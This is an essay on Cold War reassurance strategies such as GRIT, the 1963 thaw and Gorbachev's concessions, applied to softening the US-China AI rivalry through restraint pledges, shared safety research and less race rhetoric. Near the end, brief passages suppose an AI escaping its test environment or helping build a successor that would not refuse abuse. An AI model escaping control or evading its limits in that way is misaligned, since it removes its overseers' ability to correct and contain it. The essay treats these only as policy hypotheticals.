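The Soviet government newspaper *Izvestia* printed the text of Kennedy's speech two days later. Real Time 1960s' *Izvestia Publishes JFK Speech for Soviet Citizenry* gives the paper's reported circulation as more than 4.5 million. On 15 June Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and on 20 June the two governments signed the hotline agreement. Negotiators initialled the limited test ban on 25 July. The next day, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. In October Kennedy approved a large sale of wheat to the Soviet Union, and both countries backed a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit.

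The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" and treated it as a rough test of Osgood's idea. Most of the gestures mattered more psychologically than militarily, but Etzioni thought they had lowered tension enough for serious negotiation. In passages quoted by Clinton St. Quarterly, he lists several reasons why the gestures stopped. The administration thought Western hopes were running too high, West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and an election year was coming. The Soviets had also begun to offer initiatives, so Washington had to keep responding or spoil the mood. Kennedy was assassinated in November.

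It is doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood's plan. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bunn, however, says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. If Bundy was right, the summer of 1963 shows that friendly moves can draw friendly replies, but not that a government can carry out a plan like Osgood's from start to finish.

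Both leaders may also have wanted a deal already. An essay in The New York Review of Books attributes the treaty to the shock of the missile crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race. In American University's *Norman Cousins*, the historian Peter Kuznick gives much of the credit to Cousins, a magazine editor who had carried private messages between the two leaders. On this account, Kennedy's speech let them act openly on what they had been preparing in private.

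The moves also required little military sacrifice. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, and missiles were making bombers less important. Bunn counts more steps than Etzioni did, including matching cuts in the production of nuclear material and in troops in Central Europe, some of them under President Johnson. The thaw softened what the two governments said about each other, but both went on building missiles through the 1960s.

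American opinion moved as well. The speech got little response in the United States, according to American University, but by September about 80% of Americans approved of the treaty in polls. The Senate ratified it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty did not depend on inspections, unlike the full ban that many senators had distrusted.

### Gorbachev and Reagan

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985 and soon began to make concessions, some of them without asking for anything in return.

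| Date | Soviet step | American response |
|---|---|---|
| August 1985 | Stops nuclear tests and invites the United States to do the same | Goes on testing and calls the offer propaganda |
| February 1987 | Agrees to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately from missile defence | Negotiates, and signs the INF Treaty in December |
| February 1988 | Sets a date for leaving Afghanistan | Welcomes the withdrawal but goes on arming the Afghan rebels |
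| December 1988 | Announces a cut of 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks | The incoming Bush administration spends months reviewing its policy |

The political scientist Alan Collins argued that these steps resembled GRIT. In *Reply* (1999), a later defence of the argument, he called Gorbachev's use of the strategy "perhaps unconscious". Gorbachev broke one of Osgood's rules, which was to keep steps small until the other side answered. He took larger ones although Washington had given little back. He ended the moratorium on testing after about eighteen months with no American reply.

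According to Collins, the Reagan administration was intent on taking Gorbachev's concessions without giving any in return, and believed that its own toughness had produced them. Dulles had explained milder Soviet behaviour in the same way thirty years earlier. Suspicion of Gorbachev as a "clever bear" lasted longer in the United States than in Europe. Collins thinks the West Germans responded better partly because of contacts such as the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides met. Jason Ralph, in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), accepts that GRIT helped to end the military confrontation but objects that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. By Collins's account, Ralph also thinks that Americans held back because they doubted Gorbachev could deliver, not because they doubted his aims. Collins replies that the evidence from the Reagan years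 better fits an administration that wanted concessions without returning them.

Reagan's view of the Soviet Union changed more than his administration's did. On 31 May 1988, during his fourth summit with Gorbachev, the two were walking through the Kremlin grounds when a reporter asked Reagan whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an "evil empire". "No," he said, "I was talking about another time, another era." Yarhi-Milo found that leaders rely heavily on their impressions of the people they meet, and Reagan seems to have done so with Gorbachev.

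American public opinion of the Soviet Union also softened. In a Gallup poll of September 1983, just after the Soviets shot down the South Korean airliner, only about one American in ten had a favourable opinion of the country. By early 1989 a majority did. Opinion was unusually low at the time of the first poll, so the comparison exaggerates the change, and the polls don't show how much of it came from Gorbachev's steps and how much from Reagan's example. Soviet capabilities had hardly changed by 1989, when the country still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, so Americans must have revised their view of its intentions.

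### Did economic decline do the work?

The main rival explanation is that the Soviet Union was running out of money. Its economic growth had slowed since the 1970s, the armed forces took a very large share of its output, and the price of its oil exports collapsed in 1986. A government in that position had good reasons to cut its army, regardless of who led it or what Americans thought. Many conservatives add that American military strength forced the Soviets to submit, which is the deterrence model applied to the 1980s.

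Soviet economic decline surely mattered, but it had begun under Gorbachev's predecessors, who walked out of the missile talks in November 1983. A poor government can also save money quietly, or demand something in return for each cut. Mosila (2022) notes in *Mikhail Gorbachev* that theorists of international politics failed to predict the Cold War's abrupt and peaceful end, although economists had known for years that the Soviet economy was in trouble. The historian Suri (2024) thinks in *Explaining the End of the Cold War* that any persuasive account must give prominence to leaders, especially Gorbachev and Reagan, as well as to economic and social forces.

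Economic decline explains why Gorbachev made concessions better than it explains why Americans came to trust the Soviets. If anything, it should have made Americans more suspicious. A hostile state that has run out of money will also cut its army, so cuts that poverty can explain are weak evidence of the state's intentions. An American who believed the economic explanation could reasonably have concluded that the Soviets were only pausing to recover. Some officials did, and President George H. W. Bush kept his doubts until the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. Poverty could explain the troop cuts, but it does less to explain why the Soviets let foreign inspectors into missile factories or let Eastern Europeans choose their own governments.

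### Reassurance in the laboratory

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has argued that states with benign aims can always reassure each other, however suspicious they are at the start, as long as the first step is the right size. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who produced 8,046 observations.

The researchers paired the players at random for two rounds. Some players were "benign" and others "hostile", and each player knew only the odds of their partner being either kind. In the main round, both players chose whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs in dollars.

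| | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Both defect | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cooperates against a defector | 0 | 0 |

Two benign players faced a trust dilemma, while a hostile player always gained by defecting. The first round gave the players a chance to send a signal, and its payoffs were the same but multiplied by a number $s$, which varied from 0.2 to 2.

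A hostile player who fakes friendliness in the first round gives up $s/3$ dollars, whatever the partner does. The reward comes in the main round, where a benign partner who believes the signal will cooperate, and the hostile player can then take a dollar instead of 33 cents. If $t$ is the chance that the partner is benign, faking pays when

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,t > \tfrac{s}{3}, \quad \text{or} \quad s < 2t$$

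When one player in three is benign, the others gain by pretending to be benign if $s$ is below two-thirds. A benign player should not risk cooperating if $s$ is above 2. Between those limits, only benign players should cooperate in the first round, so their partners should be able to trust them completely.

The students only roughly behaved like this. Benign pairs cooperated most in the main round after a medium-sized first round. When the first round was very small, fewer than 60% of friendly moves came from benign players, and when it was very large, nearly 85% did. But even at the best size, benign pairs cooperated in the main round only a little over 40% of the time, though the model implies that nearly all of them would. The highest rate under any conditions was 54%, among players who began with a two-in-three chance that their partner was benign. When that chance was one in three, 60%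 to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even after a medium-sized first round.

Some players were too pessimistic. When benign players should have cooperated in the first round, they defected 43.4% of the time. Those who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism, the theory that states must assume the worst about each other, is wrong about what rational states would do but may describe how some people behave.

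This is bad news for the early stages of GRIT. A rival learns least from the small, safe steps that Osgood wanted to start with, and those steps are less likely to work when there is initial distrust, which is the problem GRIT is supposed to solve. Officials may play better than students, although Kertzer's comparison of elites and ordinary citizens suggests that the difference is often smaller than people assume.

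### Seeing it from the other side

Kennedy asked Americans to look at their own attitudes, and many people since have recommended trying to see a conflict as the rival sees it. In a 2024 study, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this on members of the public in China and the United States. They found signs of the thinking behind the security dilemma in both countries, especially China. Asking people to take the other side's perspective changed the policies they preferred, often toward escalation.

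The effect of imagining a Chinese official's perspective depended on what people already believed about China. Someone who thinks China wants security will imagine a nervous official and may want to offer reassurance, while someone who thinks China wants domination will imagine an official planning it and will want to act first.

Other experiments help explain why the exercise often disappoints. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, asked some Americans why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and asked others to guess those reasons. Only people who thought the issue was dangerous themselves guessed better than chance, even though the 839 participants were guessing about fellow Americans and nobody was trying to deceive them. The rest seem to have tried, but with the wrong idea of the people they were imagining. Thinking about the other group's emotions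 first did not help. Many Americans do not believe that American AI or warships threaten China, so they are badly placed to guess why Chinese officials feel threatened.

Don Casler and Dylan Groves report a more hopeful result in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, published in The Journal of Politics. They asked nearly 5,000 Americans about a proposed treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation, and told some of them to consider it first from the point of view of the leader of China or India. This barely raised support for the treaty on average, but it raised support quite a lot among independents and moderate Republicans. It did so mostly by making them feel warmer toward the other country, and it did not make them think harder about strategy.

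In *Perceiving a Competitor*, published by the US Army War College in August 2026, Abbe (2026) accepts that American officials need to understand how their Chinese counterparts think, but warns that trying to imagine it can make a rivalry worse. Competition makes accurate judgment more important but also makes people more biased, which Abbe calls a "perspective paradox". Americans tend to project their own way of thinking onto others. By Abbe's account, Chinese observers are better at adopting another person's point of view, but they see the United States more negatively than Americans see China.

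Part of Abbe's argument relies on average psychological differences between Western and East Asian cultures, which may be a poor guide to a particular general or minister. The practical advice does not depend on them. Abbe recommends "perspective seeking", which means going to find out what the other side thinks and testing one's assumptions against it. That requires people who speak the language, time abroad, and decisions slow enough for someone to notice a mistake. The Soviet weapons scientist Ken Alibek's 1991 visit to American biological sites was an example.

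### Taking back harsh words

Leaders who want to make peace with an enemy often have to explain what they used to say about it. *The Cost of Dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which 1,000 Americans were told about an invented senator who now wanted the United States to work with Iran against the terrorist group Islamic State. In every version, the senator had opposed this until military and intelligence chiefs explained the need for it. In some versions, the senator had also called Iran's rulers an apocalyptic cult and compared an agreement with them to one with the devil.

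The insult made cooperation less popular. When the senator was a Republican, the estimated share of people who strongly supported cooperation fell from 20% to 9%, and the share who strongly opposed it rose from 7% to 16%. The same words from a Democrat had a smaller effect, with shares of 13% and 11%. Americans may expect Republicans to recognize a real enemy and so find a Republican's insults more convincing.

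Reagan's career seems to contradict this, since a Republican who had called the Soviet Union evil signed a popular treaty with it less than five years later. But the senator in the experiment changed position within a single news item, without any action by Iran, whereas Reagan had years in which Americans could watch Soviet behaviour change. The experiment also doesn't rule out a leader recovering, because about 64% of all participants supported cooperation with Iran to some degree.

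### When softening worked and when it failed

Friendly steps during the Cold War had very different results. Two of the clearest failures were the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 and the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests without signing a treaty. The Soviets suddenly resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and set off more than fifty nuclear explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. They had prepared the tests in secret while their diplomats were negotiating a ban. In 1969, the Soviets took the American renunciation of biological weapons for a trick.

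| Step | Could the rival check it? | Would a hostile state have avoided it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pause in testing, 1958 | Mostly | No | The Soviets broke it when it suited them |
| American pledge on atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Probably not | Quick replies and a treaty |
| American end to biological weapons, 1969 | No | Yes | The Soviets did not believe it |
| Soviet pause in testing, 1985 | Mostly | Probably not | Washington ignored it |
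| Soviet troop and tank cuts, 1988 | Yes | Yes, if it planned an invasion | Washington believed it slowly |

Steps that the rival could not check did no good, even when they were large. American officials could verify most of the 1985 Soviet test pause, but they pointed out that the Soviets had just finished a busy round of tests and could start again at any time. Gorbachev's 1988 cuts are the best costly signal in the table because the tanks he withdrew from Eastern Europe were the ones the Soviet Union would have needed to attack the West. The American pledge of 1963 gave up as little as the Soviet pause of 1985, but it succeeded because Khrushchev was already looking for a deal, while Reagan in 1985 did not want a test ban.

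Persistence also mattered. Gorbachev kept up his initiatives for more than three years before most Americans were convinced, and he could do so partly because Soviet voters could not remove him. Within months, objections from allies and an approaching election hindered Kennedy's initiatives. Han argues in a working paper that people judge a thaw by its direction, becoming more hopeful about a rival as cooperation grows and more doubtful as it shrinks. If that is right, a government that starts with its best offer and then slows down may end up with less trust than one that starts small and builds up.

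Gorbachev's concessions also led to a backlash in Russia that GRIT's rule about matching steps to replies might have prevented. Collins quotes the Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov, who wrote in 1993 that the West saw Russian policy as a series of concessions and "very quickly learned to take it for granted". Nationalist politicians in Russia called the concessions a betrayal, and moderates had to toughen their positions in response. They turned against NATO expansion and held up START II, a 1993 treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The Russian parliament did not approve it until 2000, and it never came into force.

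## What could soften the rivalry over AI?

Gorbachev could withdraw tanks from Eastern Europe, and Western governments could count them as they left. A country that leads in AI has nothing so easy to withdraw or count, because its lead is mostly software, and its rivals worry less about what it has now than about what it might have in a few years. People who want to soften the rivalry between the United States and China have therefore proposed that the leading country promise not to abuse its lead, that scientists work together on AI safety, that politicians stop talking about a race, and that both governments treat uncontrolled AI as a common enemy.

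### Promising not to abuse a lead

A state that expects to fall decisively behind might attack its rival first. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways the US government could prevent such a war by promising not to "trample" other countries, meaning not to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They claim only that a rival might fear such an advantage, not that one is possible.

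Good behaviour today is weak evidence that a state will keep such a promise. A state that treats its rivals well while they can hit back may act differently once they cannot. Elections also change who is in charge, and people who suddenly hold enormous power may change their aims.

Patell and Guest use a simple game to show why the usual kind of costly signal fails here. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and state B does not know whether A is restrained or aggressive. A can send a signal, and B then decides whether to attack. If B holds back, A gains the advantage and decides whether to trample B. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, and an aggressive A would gain 50 from trampling B, while a restrained A would gain nothing.

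Suppose A signals restraint by making a large payment that it never gets back. A restrained A would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and then gain 50 by trampling B. An aggressive state would match any payment a restrained one would make, so B can't learn from the payment which kind of state A is. A costly signal normally works because a hostile state finds it too expensive, but here a hostile state gains more from looking harmless than a restrained one does.

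A penalty that A suffers only if it breaks its promise works better. Both kinds of state would still make the promise, so B still cannot tell them apart. But B doesn't need to if the penalty is at least 50, because then even an aggressive A does better by keeping its word. A penalty that large is hard to find. States that break promises usually lose reputation, but a state that had outgrown all its rivals might not care. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it.

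A can reassure B more easily if B doubts that A will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose that being trampled would be a loss of 50 for B, and war a loss of 10. B should then attack only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20%. If B is certain that A will get the advantage, A has to convince B that the chance of abuse is below 20%. But if B thinks there is only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that A would get it if it is, B should hold back unless it thinks abuse is more than 67% likely. American speeches and essays which insist that decisive advantage is near, and that America will have it, therefore make it harder to reassure a rival with a promise of restraint.

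Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, since none would be enough alone. The last two in the table are speculative.

| Measure | Who would act | What Beijing could see | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules for AI models | AI companies and the government | The rules, but not whether a military model follows them | Someone could remove the rule in secret, or the model might not obey it |
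| Give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action | Congress | The law | A very fast attack might fall outside the law's definition of war |
| Tighten oversight of secret weapons programmes | Congress and the Pentagon | The new procedures, but not the weapons | The change could suggest that frightening weapons are on the way |
| Keep many American AI chips in a country that could seize them | The government, companies and the host country | The data centres | The United States might take the chips back by force |
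| Build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | The armed forces | Very little without inspections | Either side might trick the sensors, and other weapons would remain |

A 2014 war powers bill to make presidents consult Congress might not have covered a first strike by AI systems. Such a strike might last only a few hours and involve no soldiers, whereas the bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week.

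Keeping chips abroad comes closest to the right kind of penalty. American companies could still use the chips remotely, so they would lose little as long as Washington kept its promise. A state that planned to trample others would be reluctant to leave its chips where it could lose them. But Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to this today, and the loss might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer.

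A stronger method would be to make abuse impossible, for instance by building AI that refuses to help with it. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and Beijing would also need proof that no secret data centre was running a different model. An AI that refused to help with abuse might still help to design a successor that would not refuse. If developers permanently fixed an AI's behaviour to prevent this, they could no longer correct its mistakes.

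Some Americans would object that any such promise is a concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that its purpose is to protect the United States from a war, and that at some points in the Cold War Washington designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the ability to win. That is a good answer if the promise stays narrow, but it might not, because Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and could interpret a promise to respect sovereignty more broadly than Washington intended. Patell and Guest want more research on how to keep rivals from using such commitments to extract less reasonable ones.

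### Sharing safety research

Scientists and companies could act without waiting for a treaty. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so every state has a reason to give away methods for keeping AI under control. They add that sharing such methods would signal cooperative intentions, but their first point undercuts this one. If even a hostile state has a reason to share, Beijing would learn little about American aims from the United States doing so. The better reason to share is that it could prevent accidents.

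Bucknall and colleagues found that rivals take the least risk when they share work on verification and common protocols. Sharing research on whether AI can help people make biological or nuclear weapons is much riskier, because the tests can involve secret knowledge. Training methods fall in between. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the training favours the ones they prefer, makes models safer but also makes them perform better, so a rival who learned the method would gain commercially. A reliable way of making AI follow instructions would also be useful in a weapon.

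American and Chinese researchers already have plenty of contact to build on. Bucknall and colleagues report that they write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors. The figures run only to 2022. The exchange has helped both countries, but it has also strengthened a competitor. In 1998 Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China whose first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory invented deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI everywhere.

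Official talks were less steady. After a meeting in May 2024, the two governments held no official AI dialogue for more than two years, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese institutions set up an AI safety research network in the same week of 2025 that Washington was pulling back from the Paris summit. Unofficial contact between the two countries continued. In October 2025, former officials and experts from both met in Beijing for the eighth round of their private talks and discussed semiconductors among other topics, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). In March 2026, researchers from the American-based Safe AI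 Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate advanced AI.

China Focus distinguishes between researchers, who went on producing technical knowledge and a common vocabulary together, and governments, which did not coordinate their rules or enforcement. The scientists' work does not by itself commit anyone to anything, but it could save time if the governments ever wanted an agreement, as the American seismographs in Kazakhstan did for nuclear testing.

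Contact between the governments can also feed suspicion. When news came out in July 2026 that Washington wanted AI talks, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was afraid of losing the lead, and pointed out that China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries (Asia Times, 2026). Dulles had similarly read Soviet concessions as proof that pressure was working. The talks went ahead, so Chinese officials either did not share the view that Washington was afraid or did not act on it.

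Xiao suggests some modest next steps for the two sides. Experts could compare methods for testing AI, agree on what their terms mean, and run exercises in which an AI failure looks like an attack. A hostile government might well take part in such an exercise to learn how the other side reacts. But it would also learn that the other side has accidents, which might make it slower to retaliate after one.

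### Dropping the word "race"

Politicians, journalists and company executives could talk about AI differently. In June 2026 Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays with this aim. The contributors include Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, the historian of war Lawrence Freedman, and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono. They all worry that talk of an arms race will come true even if it is inaccurate now. Freedman adds that domestic pressure often drove past arms races as much as foreign danger did.

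Harding would like policymakers to think of the space race instead, describing it in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* as a high-stakes rivalry that diplomacy turned into a system of rules. But in 2017 a defence contractor and a think tank used the space race to alarm Americans about Chinese AI, so the comparison may remind people of the rivalry rather than the rules.

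Another way to change the subject is to look beyond the two rivals. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports on a study of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies such as the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. These bodies disagree about methods but increasingly want the same things from AI rules, including accountability, data protection and help for workers. This gives Britain or Japan a good reason not to think of AI policy as choosing a side. The finding is less relevant to Washington and Beijing, which can agree on data protection and still fear each other's weapons.

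Some American writers also want to drop the race metaphor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* blames the competition story for making cooperation with China "anathema" to many in American industry and government. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that a race without a visible end cannot be won, so the United States should keep what advantages it can and work on the problems both countries face. In China, according to SCMP's *World does not want AI iron curtain, China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, a *People's Daily* commentary in June warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" and said that competition and cooperation should coexist, but also repeated the usual criticism of Washington.

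A hostile state could use conciliatory language as easily as a friendly one. Chinese outlets already criticize the race metaphor in English, while some Chinese writers use it freely at home. A rival would therefore learn little from a change of language unless action followed, as the test ban followed Kennedy's speech in 1963. Softer language could still help in domestic politics. Xiao argues that race talk makes politicians who propose cooperation look as if they are giving up an advantage, so a politician who had never promised to win a race would have more room to negotiate.

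In 2026 President Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official American vocabulary, which was not the change these writers wanted. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments' announcements of their new dialogue match almost phrase by phrase except for that term. A president can evidently change his own government's wording within weeks without changing the other government's.

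The evidence that new words change minds is weak. In the 2018 experiment by GovAI, the appeal to common humanity did not work. However, none of the participants were officials, and the experiment measured the effect of one short article, while the race story has been repeated for years. A long campaign might do more, but there is no good evidence for that yet.

### Uncontrolled AI as a common enemy

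Rivals may put aside their quarrel when something threatens both, and an AI that escaped human control would threaten everyone. Nuclear weapons also threatened everyone, yet the superpowers never treated them as their main enemy. The political scientist Matthew Rendall explains why in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). "Macrosecuritisation" means presenting something as a threat to the survival of all humanity rather than that of one nation.

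In *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary for a general audience, Rendall describes how leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy or even a world government after 1945. President Truman was only half convinced, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people accepted that nuclear weapons could end civilization, armies, alliances and theories of security depended on them, and getting rid of them had become very hard.

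Nuclear weapons also seem to make large wars rarer, but far worse if they happen. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year. Over a president's four-year term the risk is about 4%, which may seem acceptable if it prevents other wars. Over a century the risk is 63%, but most of that falls on people not yet born. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed far off, and they did not think they could do anything about it.

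The same could happen with AI. Rendall borrows an image from the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which kills everybody. Nobody knows where the top is, so one more rung always looks tempting. As in 1945, people disagree about whether the danger is real. Meanwhile, industries and armed forces grow more dependent on AI every year.

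Uncontrolled AI has one advantage over nuclear weapons as a common enemy. Nuclear weapons deter because they are dangerous, so governments had a reason to preserve the danger. No government gains security from the risk that its own AI might escape, so leaders could try to remove that risk and keep almost everything else they want from AI.

So far the two governments have mentioned the danger only vaguely when discussing cooperation. In May 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two leading AI powers should cooperate so that AI serves "the progress of human civilization", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The statement mentioned no threat. The September announcements promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" without naming any risks. The Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* has warned that AI might threaten human survival,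 but it favors starting cooperation on safer subjects.

Public opinion differs too. Lawfare cites a survey in which 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. It also notes that the two governments define AI threats differently. An American official who talks about a common danger may mean an AI that nobody can switch off, while a Chinese official may mean content that threatens the Party's control.

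A government can also warn of a common danger for its own advantage. It has a reason to exaggerate the danger if it is behind and wants to slow the leader down, or if it is ahead and wants to keep its lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner even used the danger as an argument for racing. A government would be more convincing if it reported its own accidents. Through the incident channel that the two countries set up in September, one could tell the other that a model had escaped its test environment, and how. A state bent on winning would probably hide such an accident, because reporting it would reveal what its laboratories were building and how badly they controlled it. But the other side could use the report to embarrass the sender, and after one leak the reports would probably stop.

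### The case against softening

The most serious objection is that the threat is real and softer language would hide it. President Trump's friendly visit to Beijing in May 2026 shows how that could happen. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists accusations his own administration was making around that time. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. The State Department had punished three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges that the mayor of a Californian city had worked as an illegal Chinese agent. If these accusations are true, a campaign to make Americans see China as a partner in a shared project would leave them less prepared for the threat.

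Softer language could also weaken support for defence without bringing more cooperation. The GovAI experiment partly supports this objection, because its warning about war made Americans less willing to invest in military AI but did not clearly make them more willing to cooperate with China. If that happened on a large scale, America would have a weaker army and no more agreements than before.

A rival can also take advantage of each of these proposals. In the game Patell and Guest describe, an aggressive state has the strongest reason to look restrained. Visiting scientists can learn more than their hosts intended. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that the underlying competition had not changed, and that future meetings would be about limiting risks and testing commitments. Heritage is a conservative think tank, but its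 approach is sensible for any of these steps, including American ones that Beijing would be testing.

Companies' interests are another reason for caution. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in September, their companies were leading the field, and a slowdown would have helped keep them there. Nvidia's call to share American technology with the world would also help it sell chips. Some of these executives have probably warned about danger sincerely for years. Transformer similarly thinks that some people who promote the race story believe it, while others want contracts and looser rules. A company's appeal deserves more weight when the company asks for rules that would burden it, such as inspections of its own data centres.

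### Precise claims in place of alarm or reassurance

Someone can take these objections seriously and still worry about how American actions affect Chinese fears. The scholars Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler use the term "security dilemma sensibility" for the ability to see how fear shapes a rival's behaviour and how one's own actions may cause that fear. In Duck of Minerva's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* (2023), a former Pentagon strategist applies this idea by suggesting questions to ask before each new military agreement, tariff or restriction. How does this make us more secure? How does it feed China's distorted view of our intentions? When China does something threatening, how much of that is a response to us?

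The strategist does not assume that China is harmless and doubts that either country has purely defensive aims. An official could answer the questions about chip exports, conclude that the controls will frighten Beijing, and keep them anyway because the military benefit is worth it. But the official would have weighed Beijing's fear as a drawback, which an enemy image tends to leave out.

They are much easier to answer if the threat is specific. The table gives three examples, using evidence about Chinese AI from late 2026.

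| Alarm | Reassurance | A claim that people can check |
|---|---|---|
| China is stealing its way to dominance | Talk of theft is Cold War hysteria | A particular group copied a particular company's models, on these dates, by this method |
| China has erased America's lead | China is too far behind to matter | The best Chinese models are probably six to nine months behind, and further behind in offensive hacking |
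| Beijing is racing to superintelligence | Beijing cares only about economic growth | The government has not pooled the country's chips, and an order to do so would show that its aims had changed |

A specific claim about a rival also suggests a specific response. If the problem is theft, American laboratories can improve their security without having to build anything faster. If the problem is that the American lead might shrink, officials can debate how many months of lead they need and what they need them for.

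American voters might accept this kind of language. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public broadly agrees with the White House that AI dominance is important. Swartz found that most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. These findings are compatible because one survey measured how much leadership mattered to people and the other measured what they would give up for it. Voters who want both a lead and rules do not need to be told that China is about to win or that it poses no danger.

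In its report on the 2018 experiment, GovAI warned that exaggerating China's abilities could increase tension, and it suggested testing how accurate information affects opinion. That test would be worth running on officials too.

Precise forecasts can be badly wrong, as those behind the missile gap were, and political pressure can distort numbers as easily as slogans. But because the missile forecasts were specific, satellite photographs could disprove them. Recording dissenting figures also helps, as the 1960 missile estimate did with the Air Force's, so that later readers can see who was wrong.
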